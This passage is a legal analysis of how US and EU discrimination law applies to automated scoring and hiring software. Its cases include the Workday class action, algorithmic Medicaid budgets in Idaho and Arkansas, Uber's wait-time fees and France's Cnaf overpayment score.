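Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In the filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also argues that, for most people in the collective, there is no evidence that any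 of these features scored them.

Workday's best evidence comes from the plaintiffs' own declarations, in which they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If the features were the main cause of the rejections, these applicants should have done better where the features were off. But people who had been rejected almost everywhere were the most likely to join the lawsuit, so comparing the success rates of all applicants with the features on and off would be much more informative. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, which leaves a serious gap in their case.

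The filings also describe a feature called Fetch, which brings past applicants to recruiters' attention. That looks more like procuring employees than anything Mobley alleged in his 2024 complaint. He can no longer pursue the employment agency theory, but another claimant might use it against a supplier whose software searches for candidates.

Members of a disability class would also be harder to identify. A court can sometimes work out an applicant's age from the year they graduated, but few CVs reveal whether someone is disabled. Depression and asthma may also affect a score differently, so evidence about Mobley might prove little about Hughes. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

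### The arguments for and against supplier liability

Workday's main argument from the statute is that the words "any agent" only make employers liable for what their agents do. Workday cites *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors were not liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. Judge Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but said she would have rejected it anyway. She reasoned that the court in *Miller* was protecting individuals with limited resources, and assumed that an employer facing liability would not let its supervisors discriminate. Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and its customers allegedly do not control its algorithms as they control their own staff.

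Judge Lin's answer deals with *Miller* but raises another problem. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the control of the person it represents, so it is harder to call Workday its customers' agent if they have little control over its algorithms. Judge Lin avoided this problem by asking which function the employer had delegated, and she relied on appeals court decisions from outside California. The Ninth Circuit could take a stricter view.

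She also worried that nobody might be liable. At a hearing she described a hypothetical supplier that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, so unless the supplier was liable, the victims would have no intentional discrimination claim against anyone. This argument is strong for intentional discrimination but weaker for a disability claim based on a tool's effects, because paragraphs (2) and (6) already make the employer liable for those effects, even if it knew nothing about how the model worked.

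For such claims, the better argument for supplier liability is practical. An applicant like Mobley would otherwise have to bring more than 100 cases, without knowing which employers had switched the software on. Even if he won one, that employer might stop using the tool while the others kept using it. A single case against the supplier could lead to a change in the model that helps every later applicant.

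The best argument against holding suppliers liable is that they know too little about the jobs to prove business necessity. The employer knows whether an accounts analyst could have a quiet room or dictation software, but a supplier with thousands of customers usually does not. It would also be unfair to hold the supplier responsible if an employer took a typing test designed for court reporters and used it to hire gardeners.

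This objection is weaker when the supplier's model itself lowers scores for gaps in employment, whatever the job. The supplier chose the training data and can test how a gap affects the score. It could also ask customers to justify using that feature before they switch it on.

Supplier liability under the ADA would still not protect applicants to firms too small for Title I, because the definition of "employer" does not cover those firms' agents either.

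### The Directive leaves suppliers to national law

The Directive has no equivalent of the ADA's "covered entity". It prohibits discrimination without specifying who must comply, and leaves remedies and penalties to member states. However, Article 5 places the duty of reasonable accommodation on employers. An applicant who needs an alternative to a test therefore has a claim under the Directive against the employer that invited her to take the test, but not against the company that designed it.

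An employer is unlikely to escape liability by blaming its supplier. In *Asociația Accept* (2013), a man who presented himself as the owner of a Romanian football club said he would never hire a gay player. The club argued that he had no legal power to recruit anyone. The CJEU held that this alone did not stop a court from presuming that the club had discriminated. An employer that uses a supplier's scores to choose its staff is more closely connected to any resulting discrimination than the club was to the man's statement.

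The supplier's liability varies between countries. In 2014 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a rejected applicant can claim compensation under the General Equal Treatment Act only from the employer, not from a recruitment agency the employer used. A software supplier would presumably have the same protection. But Ireland's Employment Equality Acts forbid employment agencies to discriminate, so an Irish court might have to decide whether a supplier of screening software counts as an agency, much as Judge Lin did.

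A claimant could try to rely on the Directive itself. In *Associazione Avvocatura per i diritti LGBTI* (2020), a lawyer said on the radio that he would not hire gay people at his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. The CJEU considered whether listeners could see him as having a decisive influence on the firm's hiring. A supplier whose model removes most applicants before a recruiter sees them arguably has such an influence. But the CJEU was deciding whether the lawyer's remarks concerned access to employment, and Italian law already provided a claim against him, so the judgment does not oblige Germany to create a claim against suppliers.

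EU product liability law does not fill the gap in supplier liability either. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but according to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability. Kelly-Lyth argues that most gaps in European equality law predate algorithms. The gap in supplier liability seems to be one of them, since the German ruling concerned an ordinary recruitment agency.

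### The supplier's model and the employer's cut-off

Suppose the accounts analyst who had a stroke applies to a company with 400 staff. The company's hiring software scores applicants using a model that the supplier trained on hiring records from dozens of its customers. The company has set the software to reject anyone who scores below 70. The analyst scores 66 and gets a rejection overnight. Without the fourteen-month gap in his CV, he would have scored 78.

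Both companies contributed to the result. The applicant would have passed despite the gap if the employer had set the cut-off at 60. He would also have passed at 70 if the supplier's model had ignored the gap. At a cut-off of 80, he would have failed even without the gap counting against him, and he would struggle to show that it was the reason he didn't get an interview.

In the United States, the applicant has a stronger claim against the employer than against the supplier. The employer used a selection criterion that screened him out, so it would have to justify marking down an accounts analyst for a gap in employment. It cannot defend itself by saying that it set only the cutoff score of 70. The supplier would argue that it only provided a score. But the employer did not decide to deduct 12 points for a gap, so the supplier did much more than a spreadsheet maker does. Under Judge Lin's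 reasoning, the supplier could be an agent of the employer, though another court might disagree.

The supplier would have a much better defence if the employer had asked it to penalise employment gaps, because the software would be applying the employer's own rule. The supplier could also defend itself if it had warned the employer about gaps caused by illness and offered a setting to ignore them. The warning would not necessarily excuse the supplier, but it would make the employer's choice to leave the setting off much harder to justify.

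Suing both companies could affect the remedy, because only the employer can reconsider the analyst for the job, while the supplier can retrain the model for every customer. Duane Morris advises employers to review their rights to audit suppliers' tools and any indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's losses. An indemnity might make the supplier pay for the employer's mistake, or the employer pay for the supplier's, but it would not change the analyst's rights.

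If he had applied in Munich, he would sue the employer under the General Equal Treatment Act, probably for indirect discrimination. The employer would have to justify how it used the score, including the penalty that the supplier's model had learned to apply for gaps. If the courts extended the 2014 ruling to software, he could not claim compensation from the supplier under that Act.

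## Public services and private businesses in the United States

If the accounts analyst never returns to work, a state agency might still use software to decide how many hours of home care he gets, and a taxi company's app might charge him for the minutes he needs to get into the car. Title II of the ADA governs the state agency, as does Section 504 if the agency receives federal money, and Title III governs the taxi company. Title I does not apply because neither is his employer.

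### Meaningful access to a public service

Title II prohibits public bodies from excluding qualified disabled people from their services, denying them the benefits of those services or discriminating against them "by reason of such disability". Section 504 is almost identical but says "solely by reason of" disability. Title I lists forms of discrimination and expressly bans criteria that screen out disabled people. Title II and Section 504 have no such list, so courts have had to decide whether a neutral formula can violate either law.

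The leading case is *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care, cut the number of hospital days it covered from 20 a year to 14. In an earlier year, 27.4 per cent of disabled hospital patients in the programme had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 per cent of other patients. The Supreme Court still ruled for Tennessee, because Section 504 gives disabled people "meaningful access" to the benefit a state offers, and they could use the 14 days of cover as fully as anyone else. The Court added that a state may not define a benefit in a way that denies disabled people the access they are entitled to, but it did not explain how to tell when a state has done so.

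This reasoning helps a state whose software decides how much of a service people get, because the state can say that the benefit is whatever the formula produces. It is more helpful to claimants when software decides whether they can use the service at all. Suppose a state unemployment office checks identity by asking claimants to blink at a phone camera, and a man with facial paralysis fails every time. The office cannot plausibly argue that the ability to blink is part of what defines unemployment pay.

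He could also rely on the Justice Department's regulations under Title II. These forbid a public body to use "criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating, whether it acts directly or through a contractor, so the office could not blame the company that wrote the software. They also forbid eligibility criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless the criteria are necessary for the service. The office needs to check identity, but it could do so at a counter. Finally, a public body must make reasonable modifications to its policies unless they would fundamentally alter the service, and letting him show his passport to a clerk would be very unlikely to do so.

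### Intent and effects

The U.S. Supreme Court's most recent case on what disabled claimants must prove is *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools, Independent School Dist. No. 279* (2025). All nine justices held that schoolchildren need only meet the same standards as other disabled claimants under Title II and Section 504. The claimant was a girl with severe epilepsy whose seizures kept her out of school until noon. Her Minnesota district refused to teach her in the evening, so she got 4.25 hours of teaching a day when other pupils got 6.5. A federal appeals court had rejected her claims because she had not shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment", a test it applied only to education.

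The Court described those standards without ruling on whether they are right. In most appeals courts, a claimant can prove a violation and get an order to stop it without showing intent to discriminate. To get compensatory damages, she generally has to show intentional discrimination, but most circuits accept "deliberate indifference." A public body is deliberately indifferent if it disregarded a strong likelihood that its action would violate her rights, even if it was not hostile toward her.

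The deliberate indifference standard suits disputes about software quite well. If auditors warn a benefits agency that its fraud model wrongly flags people with psychiatric disabilities, and the agency keeps using it, a claimant has good evidence of deliberate indifference. The same warning might not prove disparate treatment by an employer.

The standards may not last. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that the school district had raised "serious arguments" for requiring intent in every case, and that he was willing to consider them in a future case. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, replied that the phrase "by reason of" requires only a causal link between the disability and the exclusion.

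Courts disagree about whether Section 504 prohibits disparate impact. Grant (2026) explains in *Mind the Gap* that the Supreme Court only assumed in *Choate* that the section covers some unintentional discrimination. Two appeals courts have since reached opposite conclusions in cases where people with HIV complained that their health plans made them get their medicines by post or from particular pharmacies. The Sixth Circuit held in *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019) that Section 504 does not prohibit disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim in *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy* (2020), reasoning that the rule might deny the patients meaningful access to their prescription benefit. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the CVS case, but the company withdrew its appeal in 2021.

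Defendants also argue by analogy with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes and was the model for Section 504. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private claimants cannot sue under Title VI over disparate impact. The Ninth Circuit refused to extend that rule to disability in *Payan* (2021), a case about course materials that were inaccessible to blind college students. The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules under Title VI in December 2025, according to Grant. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed in 2026, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

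A claimant in the Sixth Circuit would therefore do better to ask for a reasonable modification. She can say what she needs and why, and she does not have to show how the software affects other people.

It is also uncertain whether people can sue a federal agency under Section 504, for instance over software that assesses claims for disability benefits. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund* (2026), filed in an appeal about sign language interpreters at presidential press briefings, argues that they can.

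### Idaho's budget software

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Each year the state sets a budget for every participant, who must plan their care within it. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply. The ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint*, filed the following year, alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent and said the state treated its calculation method as a secret. Courthouse News reported that the benchmark budget had dropped from $54,965 to $24,476.

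The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation. An assessor visited the participant, filled in a form of about six pages and typed the answers into a computer. The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. For one woman, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, deducted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

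The arithmetic was simple, but the state had derived the amounts from poor data. It began with the records of 3,512 participants and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one showed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set, and one region of the state was substantially underrepresented.

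Idaho argued that the remaining sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. Judge Lynn Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested many unknown ones. A large sample can also be unrepresentative, because records can go missing for reasons connected with the care people need. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or 360 to 540 people. Idaho pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget, but that did not help those who needed more. Staff could at one time reconsider budgets, and 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered went up, but the state then abolished this review.

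Participants could still appeal, but a manager would raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, which the state had not defined. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state paid nobody specifically to help with appeals. Participants also could not use the scored assessment booklet as evidence at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep the questions confidential, so a participant who thought the assessor had added up the scores wrongly had no way to prove it.

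Judge Winmill decided the case under the due process clause of the US Constitution, which limits how a government may take away someone's property. The Ninth Circuit had held in 2015 that the participants had a property interest in their benefits, and that the state's notices were inadequate because they did not explain why budgets had fallen. In 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it took away benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests, define "health and safety", let participants use the booklet on appeal, and make sure each had someone competent to help them.

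The parties settled in 2016, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to introduce a fair new system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up. Idaho also considered replacing the old assessment with one whose publisher would not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that another judge found withholding the manual unconstitutional, writing that it "defies logic" to keep it from people throughout the process, especially during appeals.

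### Arkansas and the missing notice

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should get. The state then began using an algorithm that sorted people into 23 groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

An assessor recorded that one man had no foot problems because he had no foot, and the answer counted against him. The software also mishandled cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of many people who had it, and a supplier had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes.

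Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients won in the state courts because the state had given inadequate public notice, not because of these errors. Arkansas law requires an agency to notify the public before it adopts a new rule, and the state's notice did not make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the state in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), and in May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the system until it had adopted the rule properly.

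### Why disability law played a small part

Discrimination law is hard for recipients of home care to use because everyone in the programme is disabled. The Supreme Court wrote in *Traynor v. Turnage* (1988) that a benefit for one category of disabled people need not extend to all others. The CJEU took a different approach to employment in *VL*, where it accepted that treating some disabled workers worse than others can be discrimination. *Choate* makes a claim in the United States harder still, since Arkansas could argue that it offered Dobbs 32 hours and that she had full access to them.

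Due process claims avoid both problems. A participant in Idaho only had to show that the state had used an unreliable method to reduce her benefits or had not properly explained the reduction, without comparing herself with anyone else. But due process protects people only against governments, and it works best for those who already receive a benefit. It also does not guarantee any particular amount of care, so after a defeat like the one in *Ledgerwood*, a state can publish a proper notice and make the same cut.

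Disability law could have done more in two situations. The first is an error that affects people with a particular diagnosis, as happened to people with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. If a state offers care according to need and its software miscalculates the needs of one group, members of that group can argue that they lack meaningful access to the benefit as the state defines it. *Traynor* would be a weaker defense for the state in such a case, because nobody chose to give the group less.

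A cut may also force someone into an institution. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court held that keeping disabled people in institutions without justification can violate Title II. The 16 named plaintiffs in Idaho relied on *Olmstead* for their individual claims, which were separate from the claims about the software that they brought for everyone. The Office of Legal Counsel's second opinion of June 2026 rejects much of this theory. It does not overrule *Olmstead*, but claimants can expect no help from the Justice Department.

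### Predicting which children will enter foster care

In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. It gives a family a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted likelihood that the county will place the child in foster care within two years. Staff make the decision, although the county expects them to investigate the families with the highest scores unless a supervisor disagrees.

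The Associated Press (AP) reported in January 2023 that the Justice Department's civil rights division was looking into whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. Versions of the model have used records of mental health treatment and disability benefits. The AP later described a Pittsburgh couple, both with disabilities, whose baby daughter the county had taken into care. They suspected that their disabilities had raised their score, but could not check because the county does not give scores to families. The county responded that disabled parents may also need more support.

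That response is less convincing because a high score makes an investigation more likely, which can end with the county taking the child, rather than leading to an offer of support. A parent could argue under Title II that the county discriminates against her by counting her psychiatric treatment against her. The county would reply that the score is only one consideration and that it has to look for danger to children. Title II's regulations allow legitimate safety requirements, but these must be based on actual risks, not generalisations about disabled people.

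An accurate model could still discriminate, because it predicts what the county will do, not whether a child will come to harm. If caseworkers used to remove children too readily from parents with intellectual disabilities, an accurate model will predict that they will do so again. This possibility is worth taking seriously because in 2015 the Justice Department and HHS found that Massachusetts had violated Title II and Section 504 by acting on assumptions about a mother with a developmental disability when it took away her newborn.

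The data also cover some disabled parents more fully than others. A county holds records of publicly funded treatment, but probably not of treatment covered by private insurance. Two mothers with the same depression could get different scores because one is poor.

### The federal health rules of 2024

In May 2024 HHS issued two rules that apply to software in health care. One implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which are tools, automated or not, that hospitals, doctors and insurers use to support clinical decisions. The rule forbids discrimination through these tools. It also gives organisations a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that "measure" disability or another protected characteristic, and to mitigate the risk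 of discrimination from each one (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

The duty to mitigate applies only to tools covered by the duty to identify, which leaves out many proxies for disability. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will benefit from rehabilitation. The hospital would have to examine the model if it had a field for "intellectual disability". If the model used past missed appointments instead, the hospital could argue that it need not examine it, although patients who depend on someone else for transport may miss more appointments. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but a patient would have to discover the problem herself.

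These provisions remain in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the rule, but only to the extent that they defined sex discrimination to include gender identity. In a Federal Register notice (2026), HHS listed the affected provisions, which do not include the one on decision tools, and stated that the rest of the rule still applies.

The other rule updates HHS's regulations under Section 504. It bars organisations from denying or limiting treatment by using measures that place a lower value on extending a disabled person's life. This could affect software that ranks patients for scarce care. The rule also bars child welfare agencies from relying on stereotypes or generalisations about disabled parents, so a parent in Pittsburgh could cite it if the county's agency receives HHS money.

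HHS has since lost or given up parts of this rule. On 23 September 2026, a federal court in Texas struck out its provisions on care in the community, at the joint request of the government and the states suing it. DREDF, a disability rights organisation that opposed the lawsuit, says the order applies nationwide but does not affect the rest of the rule. In May, HHS (2026) announced that funding recipients would have an extra year to make their websites and apps accessible. It later withdrew Section 504 protection from people with gender dysphoria, which DREDF (2026) condemned.

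A patient can therefore still rely on most of the two rules' provisions on software, but the Center for American Progress expects little federal enforcement because HHS cut its workforce heavily in 2025.

### Private businesses under Title III

Title III also prohibits businesses open to the public from imposing eligibility criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, disabled people from fully and equally enjoying their goods and services, unless the business can show that the criteria are necessary to provide them. A business must make reasonable modifications to its policies unless doing so would fundamentally alter what it offers.

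For example, a bank may use software that learns how each customer types and locks the account when the rhythm changes. If a customer develops a tremor, the software might lock him out every few days. The bank has a good reason to look for fraud, but it would struggle to show that it needs to check his typing when it could send him a code instead. He could also ask for the code as a reasonable modification, and then he would not have to argue about how the software affects other customers.

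Insurers have more freedom. Under 42 U.S.C. § 12201(c), they can classify and underwrite risks consistently with state law, as long as they do not use this freedom as a "subterfuge" to evade the ADA. A life insurer can therefore often charge more to someone with a serious heart condition. Courts disagree about whether "subterfuge" requires an intent to evade the law or whether an insurer must have data to support its prices. That disagreement matters for a model that raises premiums based on shopping habits, since the insurer may not know why those habits predict claims. The exception covers only the handling of risk, so it does not apply when an insurer's automated phone line cannot understand a customer with slurred speech.

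Some courts have held that Title III regulates access to a business but not the content of what it sells. In *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), the Seventh Circuit let an insurer limit coverage for AIDS far more than for other illnesses. The court compared the insurer to a bookshop, which must admit blind customers but need not stock books in Braille. An insurer could use the same argument to defend a price set by a model.

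### Businesses that exist only online

Title III applies to a "place of public accommodation", and the examples it lists are mostly physical places. Courts disagree about whether it covers businesses without a physical location. A federal court in Massachusetts held in 2012 that deaf customers could sue Netflix over its lack of captions, because the First Circuit does not limit Title III to physical buildings. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim from California because Netflix's service had no connection to a physical place. The same court later allowed a blind man to sue Domino's over its website and app because customers used them to order from its restaurants.

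The locked-out bank customer would therefore have a claim in California if his bank had branches there, but probably not if it existed only as an app, even though the software and its effect on him would be the same. Companies that make the most decisions by software are the least likely to have physical premises, so the Ninth Circuit's approach exempts many of the businesses where automated decisions matter most.

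Remedies are also weak. Private claimants under Title III can win a court order and their legal fees but no damages. Some states offer more. In California, a violation of the ADA also violates the Unruh Act, which allows damages of at least $4,000.

### Uber's waiting-time fee

In 2016 Uber began charging passengers who kept its drivers waiting. The charge started automatically two minutes after the car arrived and ran until the journey began. The software did not record the reason for the delay, so a passenger folding up a wheelchair was charged in the same way as one who was running late.

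Each fee was small, but the fees added up for regular passengers. Suppose the fee is 40 cents a minute after the first two minutes, and a wheelchair user takes five minutes to board. Because her disability makes boarding slower, she pays $1.20 a journey, or $624 a year if she travels ten times a week.

The Justice Department sued Uber in November 2021 under Title III, which covers private transport companies as well as places open to the public. It alleged that Uber had failed to modify its wait-time fee policy for passengers who need more time because of a disability. Uber replied that it had never meant the fee for people who were ready but needed longer to get in, and that it refunded disabled passengers who told it about a charge. The department alleged that some passengers had asked for a refund and not received one.

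The Justice Department and Uber settled their case over Uber's wait-time fees in July 2022. Uber agreed to waive the fees for anyone who certifies that they, or someone they often travel with, need more time because of a disability. It also agreed to pay more than $2 million, most of it to passengers who had complained, and to credit over 65,000 others with double the fees they had paid. No court ruled on whether the fees had violated the ADA, but the argument for a modification was strong. Uber could still charge everyone else, and the software that imposed the fees could waive them at almost no cost. A waiver in advance is also much better than a refund, because passengers do not have to notice and dispute each charge.

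A passenger who sued Uber alone under Title III could not have recovered even the $1.20.

The Justice Department's later cases against taxi apps have less to do with automation. It sued Uber again in September 2025, mainly because drivers allegedly refused passengers with guide dogs or folding wheelchairs. That lawsuit is relevant to software mostly because Uber disputed that it was a transport company covered by Title III. According to the department's *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, the court refused to dismiss the case in March 2026. On 9 November 2026 the department sued Lyft for $53 million on similar grounds. ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026) mentions improper fees, but the incidents it describes are all refusals by drivers.

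The waiting-time fee was easy to challenge because it appeared on the receipt and followed a rule anyone could understand. Suppose Uber instead used a model to predict how long each passenger would take to board, and included the cost in the fare it quoted. The wheelchair user might still pay $1.20 more for each journey, but she would see only one price. She would have to compare her fares with other passengers' to discover the charge, and she could not ask for a waiver until she knew about it.

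## Services in the European Union, which the Directive does not cover

The Directive would not help a wheelchair user in Brussels if Uber charged her for the time she took to board. It also would not help the accounts analyst if a model refused him a loan or life insurance, or stopped his benefits. In a 2021 survey cited by Mercat-Bruns, about a quarter of people aged 16 and over in the EU, or 87 million, reported a disability. Outside work, their protection depends largely on the country they live in.

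### Where the Directive stops

Article 3 limits the Directive to work and vocational training and excludes "payments of any kind made by state schemes or similar", including social security, so the Directive does not cover a state disability pension. It can cover a pension that counts as pay. In *Maruko* (2008), the CJEU applied it to a survivor's pension from an occupational scheme. If the analyst's employer bought disability insurance for its staff and the insurer's model excluded him, he could argue that he had lost part of his pay, but he could not argue this about a policy he tried to buy for himself.

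EU law bans discrimination in services on some other grounds. Directive 2000/43 covers race discrimination in social protection, education, housing and other goods and services, and Directive 2004/113 covers sex discrimination in goods and services. An insurer whose model rejects blind applicants may therefore breach only national law, although it would breach EU equality law if the model rejected Roma applicants.

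### The directive proposed in 2008

In July 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive to close this gap. According to the European Disability Forum's *EU anti-discrimination laws*, it would ban discrimination based on disability, age, religion or belief, and sexual orientation in education, social protection and access to goods and services.

The proposal would also classify a refusal of reasonable accommodation as discrimination, a point the existing Directive leaves open. But the Commission's text let member states allow proportionate differences in treatment in financial services where disability was a key factor in assessing risk and the insurer had accurate data. A life insurer with good mortality figures could probably charge the analyst more because of his stroke, though it would struggle to use this exception for a model that raised his premium because of a gap in his CV.

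The European Parliament supported the proposal in 2009, but the EU treaties require every government in the Council to agree to such a measure. Germany objected for years. Opposing governments argued that the proposal would cost businesses too much, that its duties were unclear and that education and social protection were matters for member states.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Czechia, Germany and Italy were reportedly the remaining opponents. The Commission reversed its decision in July 2025, after disability organisations and other campaigners protested. The proposal is therefore still pending, but a single government can block it, and the European Disability Forum still describes it as blocked.

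### The Charter and the CRPD

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds including disability. Article 26 recognises disabled people's right to benefit from measures that support their independence and participation in the community. Neither is limited to employment, but the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law. In *Dano* (2014), the CJEU held that a state was not implementing EU law when it set the conditions for certain basic benefits. A claimant who thinks those conditions discriminate against disabled people may therefore be unable to rely on the Charter.

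In *Glatzel* (2014), Germany had refused a man a licence to drive lorries because he had very poor sight in one eye. The Charter applied because the eyesight standard came from an EU directive. The CJEU tested the standard against Article 21 and upheld it for reasons of road safety. It also held that Article 26 does not by itself give individuals any rights.

Claimants may be able to avoid *Dano* when a benefits agency uses software to score them. The agency processes their personal data to produce the scores, and the GDPR governs that processing. Claimants can therefore argue that the agency is implementing EU law and must respect Article 21 of the Charter when it calculates the scores. The agency would answer that a data protection rule cannot bring the whole of social security within the Charter's scope. The claimants' argument is stronger against the scores than against the rules on who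 is entitled to a benefit.

The CRPD covers social protection, health care and insurance. Individuals cannot sue under it directly, but many member states let them complain to the UN committee once they have exhausted domestic remedies. The committee's conclusions put pressure on a government but do not bind it, so they are of little use to someone who needs a loan quickly.

### What consumer law adds

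The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, forbids lenders to discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter when they set conditions for granting credit. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

The same directive prevents lenders from using health data to assess whether someone can repay. A bank could therefore lower the analyst's score because of his low income, but it would have a weak legal defence if its model lowered the score because he regularly paid a neurological clinic. He would have to sue under the national law that implements the directive.

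Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many products and services, including smartphones, cash machines, online shops and consumer banking, to be accessible to disabled people. A bank must make its identity checks usable by disabled customers and explain its services in reasonably plain language. The man whose facial paralysis stops him blinking at a camera could therefore demand that his bank offer another way to verify his identity.

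The European Accessibility Act regulates how customers access a service but does not require the provider's decisions about them to be fair. A bank could make its application form work with a screen reader and then use a model that gives blind applicants lower scores. The Act's definition of banking services also does not include insurance, although insurers that sell policies online must make their sales websites accessible. Service providers with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover are exempt, and larger ones can argue that complying would be a disproportionate burden.

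### National laws that go further

Germany's General Equal Treatment Act bans disability discrimination in private insurance and in contracts that businesses typically make with large numbers of people on the same terms. An insurer may treat a disabled person differently only if recognised principles of risk calculation support it, so showing that a model usually works would not be enough. The Act is less useful to borrowers, because a bank can argue that a loan is not this kind of contract if it assesses each applicant, even when software does the assessing.

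Finland's Non-Discrimination Act covers nearly all public and private activity. In 2018 the country's equality tribunal applied it to a credit company, Svea Ekonomi, that had refused to let a man buy building materials on credit. The company had scored him on population statistics, in which men did worse than women and Finnish speakers worse than Swedish speakers, without examining his income. The tribunal forbade the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000. The case did not involve disability, but the Act also prohibits disability discrimination. The tribunal's reasoning would fit the case of a disabled applicant whose score fell because other people with her condition had missed payments.

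### France's score for overpaid benefits

French law also bans disability discrimination in social protection, so claimants can use it against software that the Directive does not cover. The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) pays benefits to 13.8 million households. These benefits include an allowance for disabled adults (AAH) and one for parents of disabled children. Every month Cnaf scores each household on the risk that it has been overpaid, and local offices use the scores to choose whom to check.

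In October 2024 fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They included the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the disability organisation APF France handicap. La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) relies on a 2008 French statute whose protected grounds include disability, health and economic vulnerability. It asks the court to read that statute in light of the EU directives on race and on sex equality in social security. It could not easily rely on Directive 2000/78 as well, because that directive excludes state benefits.

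Cnaf put a new version of the score into use in January 2026 and published the code. According to Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026), staff first checked 12,000 randomly chosen files and found that 18 per cent contained an overpayment of at least €600 lasting at least six months. Cnaf then used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how strongly each feature of a household was associated with such an overpayment.

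The result for each feature is an odds ratio. The model multiplies the odds of an overpayment by that number, so a ratio above 1 raises the score and a ratio below 1 lowers it. Cnaf uses two models, because in 2025 it began filling in income forms with data from employers, which should reduce errors. The final score averages the two according to how many of the last 24 months fall before and after the change. These are some of the ratios:

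| Feature of the household | Before pre-filled forms | After |
|---|---|---|
| €200 to €1,400 a month in benefits, compared with less than €200 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| €150 to €250 a month in in-work benefit, compared with none | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| A legal guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Suppose a disabled man with a part-time job receives the AAH and an in-work benefit of €200 a month, and the first model would otherwise put his risk at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9). The model multiplies those odds by 1.5 and by 1.9, which raises his risk to about 24 per cent. If a legal guardian managed his file, the risk would fall to about 9 per cent. Cnaf explains that guardians help with the forms, so there are fewer mistakes.

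### How the French score treats disabled people who work

La Quadrature du Net studied code from older versions and reported in 2023 that receiving the AAH while working was among the factors that raised a score most. An innocent explanation is that AAH recipients with ordinary jobs have to report their income every quarter, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. But a disabled person who found work still became more likely to face an investigation.

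La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) states that disability benefits increase a score. If this refers to the current code, it is overstated, because the new version has no variable for these benefits. Cnaf's explanation of their absence is not quite consistent. At one point it says that it excluded all variables matching protected grounds from the outset, except those on economic situation. At another it says that it considered disability benefits, because benefit rules could justify using them, and dropped them only when they added too little to the prediction. On the second account, Cnaf could put them back if they added enough to the prediction in its next sample.

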